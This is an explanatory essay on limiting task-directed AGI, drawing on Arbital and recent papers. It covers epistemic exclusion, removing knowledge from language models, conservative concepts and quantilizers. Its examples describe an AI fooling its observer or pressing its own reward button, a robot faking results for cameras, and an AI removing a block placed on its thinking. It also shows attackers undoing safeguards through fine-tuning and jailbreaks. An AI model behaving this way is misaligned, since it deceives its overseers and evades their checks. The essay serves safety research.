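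In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano wrote that he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the limit makes the problem much easier. He argued that if a control method works only until the AI starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway. That is a good reason not to rely on the limit alone, and Arbital doesn't recommend doing so. According to Arbital, a behaviorist genie would probably need most of the other safety work too, including corrigibility.

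Arbital calls the idea only "possibly" good, though it adds that few other restrictions might make an AI safer without making it useless. *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a limited ability to model minds "a plausible desideratum" for early general AI. Neither text says that a pivotal act requires it.

### A fact the system never learns

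Behaviorism is one case of a more general idea, epistemic exclusion. Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes an AI that does not model some particular part of reality and, if the property is reflectively stable, doesn't want to. He asked how to build a machine that never knows or cares what is in your basement but predicts everything else in the world very well. He knew of nobody who had investigated this.

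There is a toy version in the Wumpus world, a textbook puzzle in which an agent explores a grid of dark squares to find gold and avoid pits. The designers want an agent that looks for the gold but feels no pressure to know what is in the upper-right corner. This is harder than it sounds because of the value of information. If *x* stands for the contents of the corner, *a* for an action and *U* for utility, then a free look at the corner is worth

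$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The first term is what the agent expects to get if it looks before acting, and the second is what it expects if it acts without looking. The difference is never negative, and it is zero only if one action is best whatever the corner contains. Suppose the gold has a 30% chance of being in the corner and a 70% chance of being in one other square, and the agent has time to visit only one. It succeeds 70% of the time without looking and every time if it looks first, so the look is worth 0.3.

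A penalty for looking at the corner doesn't help much, because the agent can look at the other square instead. If there is no gold there, it knows the gold is in the corner. The designers might then freeze the agent's estimate for the corner, so that nothing it sees can change the estimate and looking has no value. But in the Wumpus world a pit makes the neighbouring squares breezy, so the frozen estimate makes the agent worse at predicting breezes. If the agent is also learning to predict breezes, it may begin to keep track of "whatever makes that square breezy", which is a new estimate of what is in the corner.

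Yudkowsky expected naive designs for the basement to fail in this way. He also gave the example of a brilliant mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9. The mathematician would have to avoid applying this standard test to 333, and also avoid multiplying 3 by 111. Arbital describes the same difficulty for an AI that is never to think about its own shutdown button. The best explanation of what the AI observes includes the button, so a general search for good explanations tends to lead the AI back to it.

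Still, most purposes don't require perfect ignorance. Yudkowsky noted that in practice there is some reason for keeping a subject out of an AI's knowledge, and that excluding only part of the subject may satisfy that reason. For example, an AI might be ignorant enough if it knows that its operators exist and go home at six but can't predict which argument would persuade them.

### Excluding distant superintelligences

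Preventing a task-directed AGI from thinking about superintelligent aliens seems to rule out little useful work. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* points out that no known task, short of a sovereign's, requires such thinking. The thinking could also be dangerous, because an AI that models a hostile mind in enough detail is in effect running that mind, which might take control of the AI or blackmail it.

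A more peculiar attack works through the AI's beliefs about where it is, as Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains. A distant superintelligence could simulate *N* copies of a young AI on Earth. If the AI can't tell itself from the copies and considers each equally likely, it gives itself a probability of only

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

of being the original. With a million copies, it becomes almost certain that the "programmers" behind its keystrokes belong to a simulation. If its goal is to do what its programmers want, whoever runs the simulation now decides what that means. No signal has to reach Earth, since the AI's own reasoning about the distant mind does the damage.

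Christiano, commenting there, thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering something people can imagine. He preferred to fix the AI's reasoning. If it keeps predicting that it is in a simulation and keeps finding that it isn't, it should learn to stop predicting it. The reply was that the belief might be correct, and a method that removes only false beliefs won't remove it if the aliens really do run a million copies.

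*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the exclusion itself could fail. In its scenario, a limited superintelligence reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story in which hackers suspect that their opponent's messages come from outside Earth. It wonders about its own situation and notices a strange block in its thinking. It reasons that its makers probably put the block there to protect it, but that hostile aliens posing as its makers might have done so instead. The AI removes the block to rule this out. If this is right, such exclusions are metastable, meaning they last only until something disturbs them. The scenario requires an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own thinking and is allowed to read science fiction, so a system with approved topics and fixed algorithms would be less exposed to it.

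### Why abilities are hard to separate

Another of Arbital's subtypes of task AGI is limited to fixed algorithms that people understand. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of a system on a very large computing cluster that works out protein folding and builds nanotechnology while people continuously monitor which problems it is working on. Without self-modification, much of the difficulty with reflective stability would disappear.

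Intending to build such a system isn't enough. An AI that would prefer to think differently might build a tool outside itself that thinks in the preferred way, just as people invented calculators because they couldn't rewrite their brains to do arithmetic well. Watching for this would take a lot of work, because the system might try to set up a new domain for modelling people once per second, and a person would have to check every attempt.

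Instrumental convergence makes all such limits hard to keep. Yudkowsky expected that designers would have to suppress the incentive to gain knowledge and resources "all over the place". He also thought that a general intelligence would not have separate modules for cars and planes whose strengths designers could set independently. An expected-utility maximizer may also have no "drive" or "emotion" component to remove, though some people propose this as a way to curb an AGI's ambitions. Designers can find where a capability separates cleanly only if they understand the system's internal processes quite well, so limiting its domain depends partly on transparency.

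A project that limited its system might also fall behind its competitors. In comments on Arbital, Christiano wrote that a plan to build inefficient AI and then coordinate against efficient AI seemed doomed unless the world became convinced that its situation was dire. The reply was that a well-funded project with a lead might not need self-improvement to finish first, though nobody knew in advance whether that would be true.

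### What a pivotal task needs

Arbital mentions nanotechnology and brain uploading as tasks for a limited AGI. It doesn't list the domains they involve, but a rough division might look like this:

| Task | Domains it needs | What the designers might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Designing nanomachines in a laboratory | Chemistry, physics, protein folding, engineering | People, the AI's own design, distant civilizations |
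| Releasing nanomachines that melt GPUs | All of these, plus computer hardware and the places where it is found | Detailed psychology, though people would try to stop the machines |
| Scanning and running a human brain | The laboratory domains, plus cell biology and computing | Psychology, if somebody else judges the result |

The proposal suits the laboratory task best. It is less suited to melting GPUs, because the machines doing this would operate among people who react to them, and an AI that can't anticipate those reactions may fail or cause harm by accident.

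Uploading seems to require knowledge of minds, which a behaviorist genie lacks. Arbital treats it as an open problem how to tell a task AGI to simulate a scanned brain accurately enough that the simulated person isn't "crazy or psychotic". The system has to know which details of a neuron matter for thought, or somebody has to find out by testing. A commenter under *Oh, melting the GPUs would not actually be a pivotal act* suggested a way around this. The limited AGI would design a nanotechnology system that scans living tissue in general, and would practise only on tissue from outside the brain, or on very small brains. People would then use the scanning system without the AGI, first on increasingly complex animals and finally on humans. The operators would therefore need the knowledge of minds, and would have to do the most delicate part themselves. The commenter expected an inefficient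 emulation but didn't think the plan was obviously doomed.

### Removing knowledge from language models

Large language models have made some of this testable, but they are an awkward starting point because they learn a good deal about minds from the text people write. Even a mathematics textbook contains examples about people. Researchers have mostly tried to remove knowledge of a narrower subject, the biology that could help someone make a weapon.

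The direct method is to keep the subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments such models read. Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which were about 8.4% of the main training documents. The strict version deleted every flagged document. A milder version, which they used only in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and deleted about 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

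The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers added safeguards after training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards of that kind within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so a patient attacker could train them on much more.

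Later safeguards fail so quickly partly because they often leave the knowledge in place. "Unlearning" methods try to erase a subject from a finished model, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) lists several ways the subject comes back, including jailbreaks, rephrased questions and even harmless fine-tuning on another subject.

Filtering has its own weakness, which is labels. Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are actually hazardous. They developed a method that depends less on labels, a variant of an earlier technique called gradient routing. It reserves a small part of the network, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, for the unwanted subject and leaves the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, for everything else. Training then works as follows:

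1. When a text clearly belongs to the unwanted subject, the method computes the usual correction to every parameter but sets the correction to $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ to zero. Only the reserved part learns from the text.
2. When a text is clearly harmless, the method switches $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Texts with uncertain labels train the whole network normally.
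4. After training, the developers set $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$.

The third step leaks less than one would expect because, once the reserved part has begun to handle the subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change the reserved part too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject. When the labels missed some of the Spanish, their method removed the language better than filtering did, though the model's English was slightly worse. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

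In a larger test, researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the model's original performance, compared with 13 million for a well-known unlearning method. A strict filter matched the 92 million, but it also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. That would be a serious loss for a nanotechnology task, which requires chemistry and a good deal of biology.

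*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the technique from knowledge to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the model may learn tricks its developers didn't intend. When a detector flags such a trick, the method blocks the update to the parameters the developers will keep and doubles the update to the removable ones, which leaves the overall pressure to learn unchanged. This is closer to what a task AGI would need, since many of the dangers on Arbital's list are things a system does.

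### Missing knowledge and blocked use

A model can fail to give a dangerous answer because it doesn't know the answer, or because something stops it from using what it knows. Anthropic relied on the second in November 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions, one with safeguards and the other with restricted access. In Arbital's terms, safeguards around a model that has the knowledge are closer to opposition than to limitation.

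But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Their models only answered single questions and had no task that the missing biology would have helped with, whereas a task AGI would have one. If it can read a library and needs virology to complete an order, it is in the same position as the agent that wants the gold but is not allowed to know what is in the corner. Filtering keeps a subject out of the training data, but Yudkowsky's exclusion also requires that the system not go looking for it later.

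## Telling the system what counts as the goal

Designers who have limited what a system knows still have to get it to take an order as they meant it. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* uses the example "just give Sally a strawberry". People know well enough what they mean by "strawberry" as long as nobody is trying to fool them. The problem is to convey that meaning to the AI, so that it brings an edible strawberry instead of a plastic or poisonous one. This deliberately leaves aside how to stop the AI from mugging someone for the strawberry, how to limit side effects, and what philosophers might conclude about the word.

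### Strawberries and buttons

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a training arrangement in which one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam, and another watches from a control room and presses a button when she sees a strawberry. After training, the AI supplies the objects. It might then make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the observer, or a small robot that runs to her button and presses it. Either would get the button pressed, which is the AI's only evidence of success. Adding a third person with an override button doesn't help much, because the AI could fool or bypass that person too.

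The strawberry leads to the label through a chain of causes. Somebody carries it to the pedestal, and the observer sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. The people want the label to refer to the strawberry, but concepts further along the chain fit the data better. Suppose the observer slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "strawberry" can't explain that label. If such accidents happen 3 times in 1,000 examples, "strawberry" predicts 99.7% of the labels, while "whatever presses the button" can predict all of them. A system that selects concepts only for accuracy will select the second one once it understands enough about people and accidents of this kind.

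Testing may not reveal this problem, because an early system that understands fruit but not psychology could learn the right concept and behave well, then switch to the wrong one as it learned more. A behaviorist genie would be less able to plan around the observer's beliefs, though it could still build the little robot. Designers might also forbid the learned concept from referring to the observer or the button, but the AI could then find a very complicated "property of the strawberry" that amounts to a description of what fools her. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital suggests capping the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, and describes the problem as hard but not hopeless.

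A similar difficulty arises when an AI sees only pixels. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, pointed out that such an AI may learn to pursue a pattern of pixels and hold a picture in front of its own webcam. He proposed a toy version of the problem, in which researchers give an algorithm the ability to fake its own sense data and show that it pursues the real object anyway. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano passed on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a similar failure that had already happened. A robot that was learning to put a block in a slot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The researchers seem to have fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. Christiano noted that there are many ways to solve this problem and that the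 case doesn't show its full difficulty.

Taylor and colleagues sketched a more general remedy for a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. The designers put a real sandwich there, and the system records the state *G* that it believes the world is in. It summarizes any state *S* as a short list of features $\phi(S)$ and scores it by its distance from *G*:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

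The features have to distinguish a sandwich from a fake. A printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale produce the same readings as a sandwich. But moving the camera would expose the photograph, so features that help to predict future observations should separate the two. Such features fail if the system connects its sensors to a virtual world it has made, where everything it will ever observe is consistent with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggested also requiring the features to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still look around and see an empty table, so that moment is far from *G*. If the features can only change slowly, the next moment must also be far from *G*.

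They had not formalized this idea. They also noted that a system is more likely to build a virtual world if the real task is very difficult. Making a sandwich is easier than simulating one convincingly, but that may not be true of copying a strawberry cell by cell.

The approach assumes that a system has a goal its designers can isolate. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano complained that it was hard to think clearly about these problems without at least a rough picture of the whole system. Yudkowsky replied that the idea is clear for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, whose goal concept is the set of worlds it steers toward. He conceded that a separate goal is harder to find in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

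### Simple and narrow

A system that has learned to look at the strawberry can still draw the boundary of "strawberry" too widely. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that it should look for a rule that is simple but also counts as few things as possible as instances. Suppose somebody has a category of numbers in mind, and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit:

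| Rule | Other numbers it admits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and $9^{999}$ | Simple but not conservative |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 | Slightly less simple, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None | Conservative but not simple |

Ordinary learning favors the first rule. The last is useless for a task, since it admits nothing new. A designer could express the compromise by choosing, among the rules *h* that fit every example, the one with the lowest value of

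$$K(h) + \lambda\,|h|$$

where $K(h)$ is the length of the rule's description, $|h|$ is the number of things it admits, and $\lambda$ sets how much narrowness matters. With $\lambda = 0$ the odd numbers win, and with a very large $\lambda$ the bare list does.

Neither quantity is easy to determine. Emma Borhanian, another commenter on Yudkowsky's list, doubted that the bare list is more complex than the primes from 3 to 19. Four numbers take little space to write down, whereas a learner that doesn't have the concept of a prime must first define it. The ranking in the table therefore depends on what the learner already knows and how many examples it has.

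In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the bare list clearly fails. A system scans 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a screwdriver. If it uses the simplest concept, it might make a minuscule one because that is cheap. If it uses the smallest possible concept, which covers only the screwdrivers it scanned, it might report that it can't make any, since it can't duplicate one to the precision of the scan. Taylor and colleagues wanted something "pretty average", but weren't sure that the concepts people would call conservative have anything in common that a designer could define.

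### The burrito problem

The standard test is to have a task AGI make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the examples need not exclude poison, and a burrito full of botulinum satisfies it. The designers can add a burrito containing botulinum and label it "no", but the AI may learn to avoid only botulinum. They can then add burritos containing ricin and radioactive iodine-131, but they would have to think of every way a burrito can kill someone, and a single omission could be fatal.

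More data doesn't necessarily solve this. According to a comment under *Communicating concepts in value learning*, an engineer AI that had seen millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones would still be likely to fail disastrously, because the examples cover hardly any of the things it could build.

Conservatism relies on the good examples. All five burritos happen to be free of poison and of every other problem that nobody thought to mention, so a narrow enough concept excludes poisoned burritos without anyone having to mention poison. The concept must still allow a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five. It must also apply to the burritos themselves, not just their images, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical on camera. The AI therefore has to infer what caused each image and define the concept by those causes.

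Narrow concepts don't give an AI good values. An AI that had to produce smiles under a conservative concept might make only smiles on real human faces, which is better than filling the universe with microscopic ones. Arbital adds that if it also planned conservatively, it might use existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones, and breed people through pregnancy instead of assembling heads. That outcome is still horrible, and conservatism works best when the task is reasonable to begin with.

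### Unusual steps and ambiguous examples

Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. An AI that makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them is less likely to do something unexpected than one that builds it with nanomachines. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but it stays on the ground because the players did.

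This could catch mistakes elsewhere in the design. If a measure of low impact has a loophole and the AI decides to turn everything in reach into pink cars, its plan will include a step such as taking stars apart for paint, which no earlier plan included. Sometimes, however, the unusual method is best. If a nanomachine would make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could, the AI could flag that step and ask a person to approve it, though human checking has its usual limits.

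An AI may also need to ask what its instructions meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a fable about a neural network trained to spot enemy tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize bright pictures instead. A person looking at the same photographs might have asked whether the tanks or the weather mattered.

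Standard methods of querying the user can miss this. Many learning programs select cases near the boundary they have already drawn. A program that classified by brightness might show its user random patterns of medium brightness, and the puzzled user would answer "no tank" each time. Those answers would only raise the brightness the program required for a tank. The program needs a way to detect that a completely different concept also fits the original photographs. Arbital suggests having it generate examples of its current concept and compare them with those photographs. Bright pictures of an empty field would look obviously different from pictures with tanks in them.

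Taylor and colleagues described a method called "knows what it knows" learning. The program keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, classifies an object only if they all agree, and otherwise asks for the correct classification. Under certain conditions it asks only a limited number of times and makes no serious errors, which matters if one error can be a catastrophe. A conservative concept could then be the set of things that all the hypotheses accept. But one of the hypotheses has to be right, and in 2016 efficient methods existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

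The AI also needs to ask some questions in words. If it is uncertain whether "strawberry" means "whatever presses the button," it could test this by pressing the button itself, but the experiment would confirm the wrong answer.

Christiano suspected that a reasonably sophisticated AI could work out what its user would say about a new picture, so the hard part was getting it to care. The reply was that an AI can't rely on knowing what a "user" is, or what users want, while it is still learning those things from examples.

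### Learning from good burritos alone

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's 2016 paper, tried to make conservatism precise without any negative examples. In her proposal, a system studies burritos and learns a probability distribution *b* over possible burritos. Its factory can make only some of them, the feasible set *f*, so it picks at random from *b* restricted to *f*. This is dangerous if everything in *f* is strange. Taylor therefore measured the unnaturalness of the restricted distribution, in bits, as

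$$k = -\log_2 P_b(B \in f)$$

where *B* is a random burrito from *b*. If half of all natural burritos are feasible, *k* is 1. If one in 1,024 is, *k* is 10.

The measure limits how much harm the restriction can add. Restricting *b* to *f* multiplies the probability of each feasible burrito by $1/P_b(B \in f)$, which is $2^k$. Therefore, for any cost *c* that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{b|f}[c(B)] \le 2^k\, \mathbb{E}_b[c(B)]$$

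At 10 bits, a feasible burrito is on average at most 1,024 times as harmful as a natural one, even if nobody can say what the harm might be. The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because ten independent burritos at 10 bits each add up to 100 bits, and a factor of $2^{100}$ is too large to be reassuring. A strict limit on *k* would also stop the system from using almost any new method, including harmless ones.

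Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection to the measure in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017). He supposed that a distant gamma-ray burst had raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain while the system was studying burritos, and that the radiation had faded by the time the system had to make one. No ordinary burrito would then match the examples, so *k* would be infinite. (It would be very large instead if the learner never assigned a probability of exactly zero.) If bits of tin foil had also sometimes got into the original burritos, *b* would allow some metal. The system could then fill its burritos with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon-12 until the proportion of carbon-14 is right, and these would count as more natural than any burrito made in the usual way.

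Taylor replied that a burrito containing nanomachines would surely be very unnatural, since natural ones don't contain any. Armstrong agreed but said that such burritos were only improbable, whereas his scenario ruled out ordinary ones completely. He conceded that he should perhaps have chosen a better example, but his general argument doesn't depend on this one. If all the examples given to the system share an accidental peculiarity, ordinary cooking may be unable to reproduce it, while a clever and dangerous method can.

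Developers of language models use a closely related safeguard. While training a model to earn reward, they penalize it for drifting from an earlier version that only predicts text. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For Taylor's restricted distribution, this divergence is exactly *k*. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that the safeguard is no longer reliable for an advanced agent if the earlier model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. Such a predictor has to assign some probability to many things the person might do in an unfamiliar situation, so bad behaviour there can incur only a small penalty. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, though an experiment with a language model suggested that the theory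 might apply in practice.

### Whether conservatism needs separate work

Christiano (2016) thought that a good learner would be conservative without being designed that way. He felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend "burrito" correctly from examples alone. But suppose the designers have a judge, a process they can run to decide whether something is a burrito. A system that earns reward when the judge approves has an incentive to avoid mistakes. If it can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it will use that concept, because definite burritos reliably earn reward. He also suggested making the thing most likely to be a burrito under all the plausible meanings of the word, instead of the thing most burrito-like under one of them.

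Yudkowsky said he didn't understand this at all. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof machine that rates burritos and recognizes poisons its builders have never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each check as the maker uses on each burrito, and still add only half to the total computation. He thought this was probably enough but called it the biggest open problem for his approach. If he is right about the judge, conservatism needs little separate work. But if the judge misses a poison, "definitely a burrito" becomes "definitely something the judge will accept", which is the same failure as pressing the button.

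Another commenter on Arbital asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier tries to avoid them in some sense, and that the real trouble is ambiguity in the examples that nobody has noticed. Someone then wrote the idea as a formula for the learner to minimize:

$$100(1-\lambda)\,\text{FP} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{FN} + \lambda R$$

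FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, and *R* is the complexity of the rule. If FP counts only errors on labelled examples, this formula doesn't help. "All odd numbers" makes no errors on the seven numbers in the example, so multiplying its errors by 100 changes nothing, and it still beats the narrower rules because it is simpler. The dangerous errors concern things nobody has labelled, and a penalty on the size of the concept also covers those.

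### What current detectors miss

Conservatism requires a system to recognize when something is unlike its examples. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and much of the work uses image classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual approach can't work reliably. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. The researchers tested detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence. When these detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

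They also tested the obvious fix, which is to add a category for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The category has the same problem as the list of poisons, since it covers only things that resemble its examples.

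Probability models such as Taylor's *b* have a different weakness. How probable a burrito is among good burritos doesn't show whether it would be even more probable among poisoned ones. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they worsened a model of the familiar images.

The hardest cases are those that look nearly right, such as a poisoned burrito. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares ten existing detectors by a score in which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. ReAct, which has the best average, scores 96.3 on a collection of nature photographs but only 73.0 on unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones. At a setting that accepts 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepts 17% of the nature photographs and 78% of the lookalikes.

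Pessimism about uncertain rewards has done better, though on easier problems. Developers often have a language model write *N* answers and pick the one that a reward model, a network trained to predict quality, scores highest. With a large *N*, this tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error $\alpha$ is large on unusual answers, and they subtracted it from the reward $\hat r$:

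$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}} = \hat r - \lambda\alpha$$

On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With pessimism, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of non-mathematical reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with pessimism. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best there, reaching 22.1% with 512 answers. Familiarity doesn't measure correctness, though, and in an example that Yu and colleagues examined, the method moved a long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer didn't follow the usual format.

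Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived how large the penalty should be. If a reward has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and roughly follows a bell curve, a cautious system should use

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. Suppose that ten reward models rate a strange burrito, and eight give it 1 while two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance about 0.18, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the burrito scores 0.62. It loses to an ordinary burrito that all ten rate at 0.7. But if all ten overlook the same poison, the variance is zero and so is the penalty. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks what the models really don't know. Estimating it from a few models is also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% for five of them.

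### A task without precedents

MIRI's writers on Arbital present conservatism as one possible component of a task AGI, not a requirement for every one. They add that wherever the designers rely on it to prevent a disaster, it becomes "mission-critical" and must have no loopholes. A powerful search for the best plan might find the one dangerous thing that a narrow concept still includes. The system could flag an option as suspicious if it is the only conservative one with the special property the search is looking for. But every event the AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so this rule might flag everything.

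A pivotal task makes the designers depend more on conservatism but gives them fewer examples to show the AI. How much this matters depends on whether the result or the method is new. For the strawberry task, people can show the AI any number of strawberries, so it can still learn a narrow concept of the result, but nobody can show it a safe way to copy one cell by cell. Conservative planning would flag nearly every important step, and the people checking those steps would have no precedents either. For the GPU example, people could show the AI melted chips but no self-replicating machines that melted chips and then stopped. For an uploaded person, both the result and the method would be new.

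Designers might reduce the problem by having the system favor familiar parts when it makes a plan. A new molecule can consist of familiar bonds, and the system could prefer laboratory steps that chemists already use. But familiar steps can combine into something unprecedented, such as a self-replicating machine made of tiny machines, so the system would also have to judge the combination.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized, pessimistic agent that learns from a human mentor. Its designers can make the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events as close to 1 as they like, without telling it which events are bad, and it still performs at least about as well as its mentor. Researchers can compute its behaviour only for very simple models of the world. Even a practical version would be a poor fit for a pivotal act, because ending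 the acute risk period would itself be an unprecedented event, and nobody would need the AGI if a human mentor could already do what the plan requires.

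## Limiting how hard the system optimizes

Even a narrow concept of "burrito" may include one dangerous burrito, and a thorough search will find it if it scores highest. Mild optimization limits how hard the system searches. A mildly optimizing AGI told to paint one car pink does a decent job on one car and then stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* lists thirteen other names for the property, including "casual optimization" and "optimehzation", but doesn't define it precisely enough to program.

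In 2016, Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems were mild only because they weren't capable of optimizing harder. Programmers sometimes hold a system back on purpose. For example, chess programs for casual players look fewer moves ahead than they could, so that the players can win some games. A general limit would need a measure of how hard a system is optimizing, and it wasn't clear what that measure should be.

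### Caps and thresholds

Capping the score wouldn't stop the AI from optimizing too hard. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and nothing extra for further cars. Like the broom with its cauldron, it would still try to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, for example by painting a second car in case the first turns out not to count. If there is always a slightly better plan that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the AI will use all the energy it can reach. Limited computing power doesn't make it optimize mildly either. In the talk that MIRI published in 2017, Soares called the broom's program only "sorta-argmax" because it has no time to compare every action, but it still floods the workshop.

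They could instead set a threshold and let the AI carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Bostrom suggested this approach, called satisficing, in *Superintelligence*. It allows the AI to stop after one car, but it also allows a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would easily meet the threshold, so satisficing works well only if the system finds the easy plans first.

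A satisficer's threshold may be passed by a plan to become a maximizer. Arbital therefore describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of thinking, but also of others. Preventing it from editing its own code doesn't solve this, since it could build a second AI that maximizes. Also, when several options pass at some step in its reasoning, it can take the top one as easily as a random one.

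A limit on effort has a similar gap. A sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid work might build an AGI to do it for them, which could take only modest effort. Yudkowsky therefore set two conditions for a solution. The system must not try so hard that it seeks out every loophole in a definition such as "low impact", and it must not approve of building anything that optimizes harder.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

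Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-developed attempt to meet both conditions. The designers supply a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. They also choose a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it collects actions until their combined probability under $\gamma$ reaches *q*.
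3. It picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $\gamma$.

With *q* = 0.01, this is roughly like asking each of a thousand people for a plan, keeping the ten plans that score best, and picking one of those at random. If *q* is 1, the system imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions people might conceivably take.

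Written as a formula, the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a* is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below it} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary gets the leftover probability. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this is also at most $\gamma(a)/q$. When several actions tie at the boundary, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to $\gamma$, which avoids an arbitrary tie-break.

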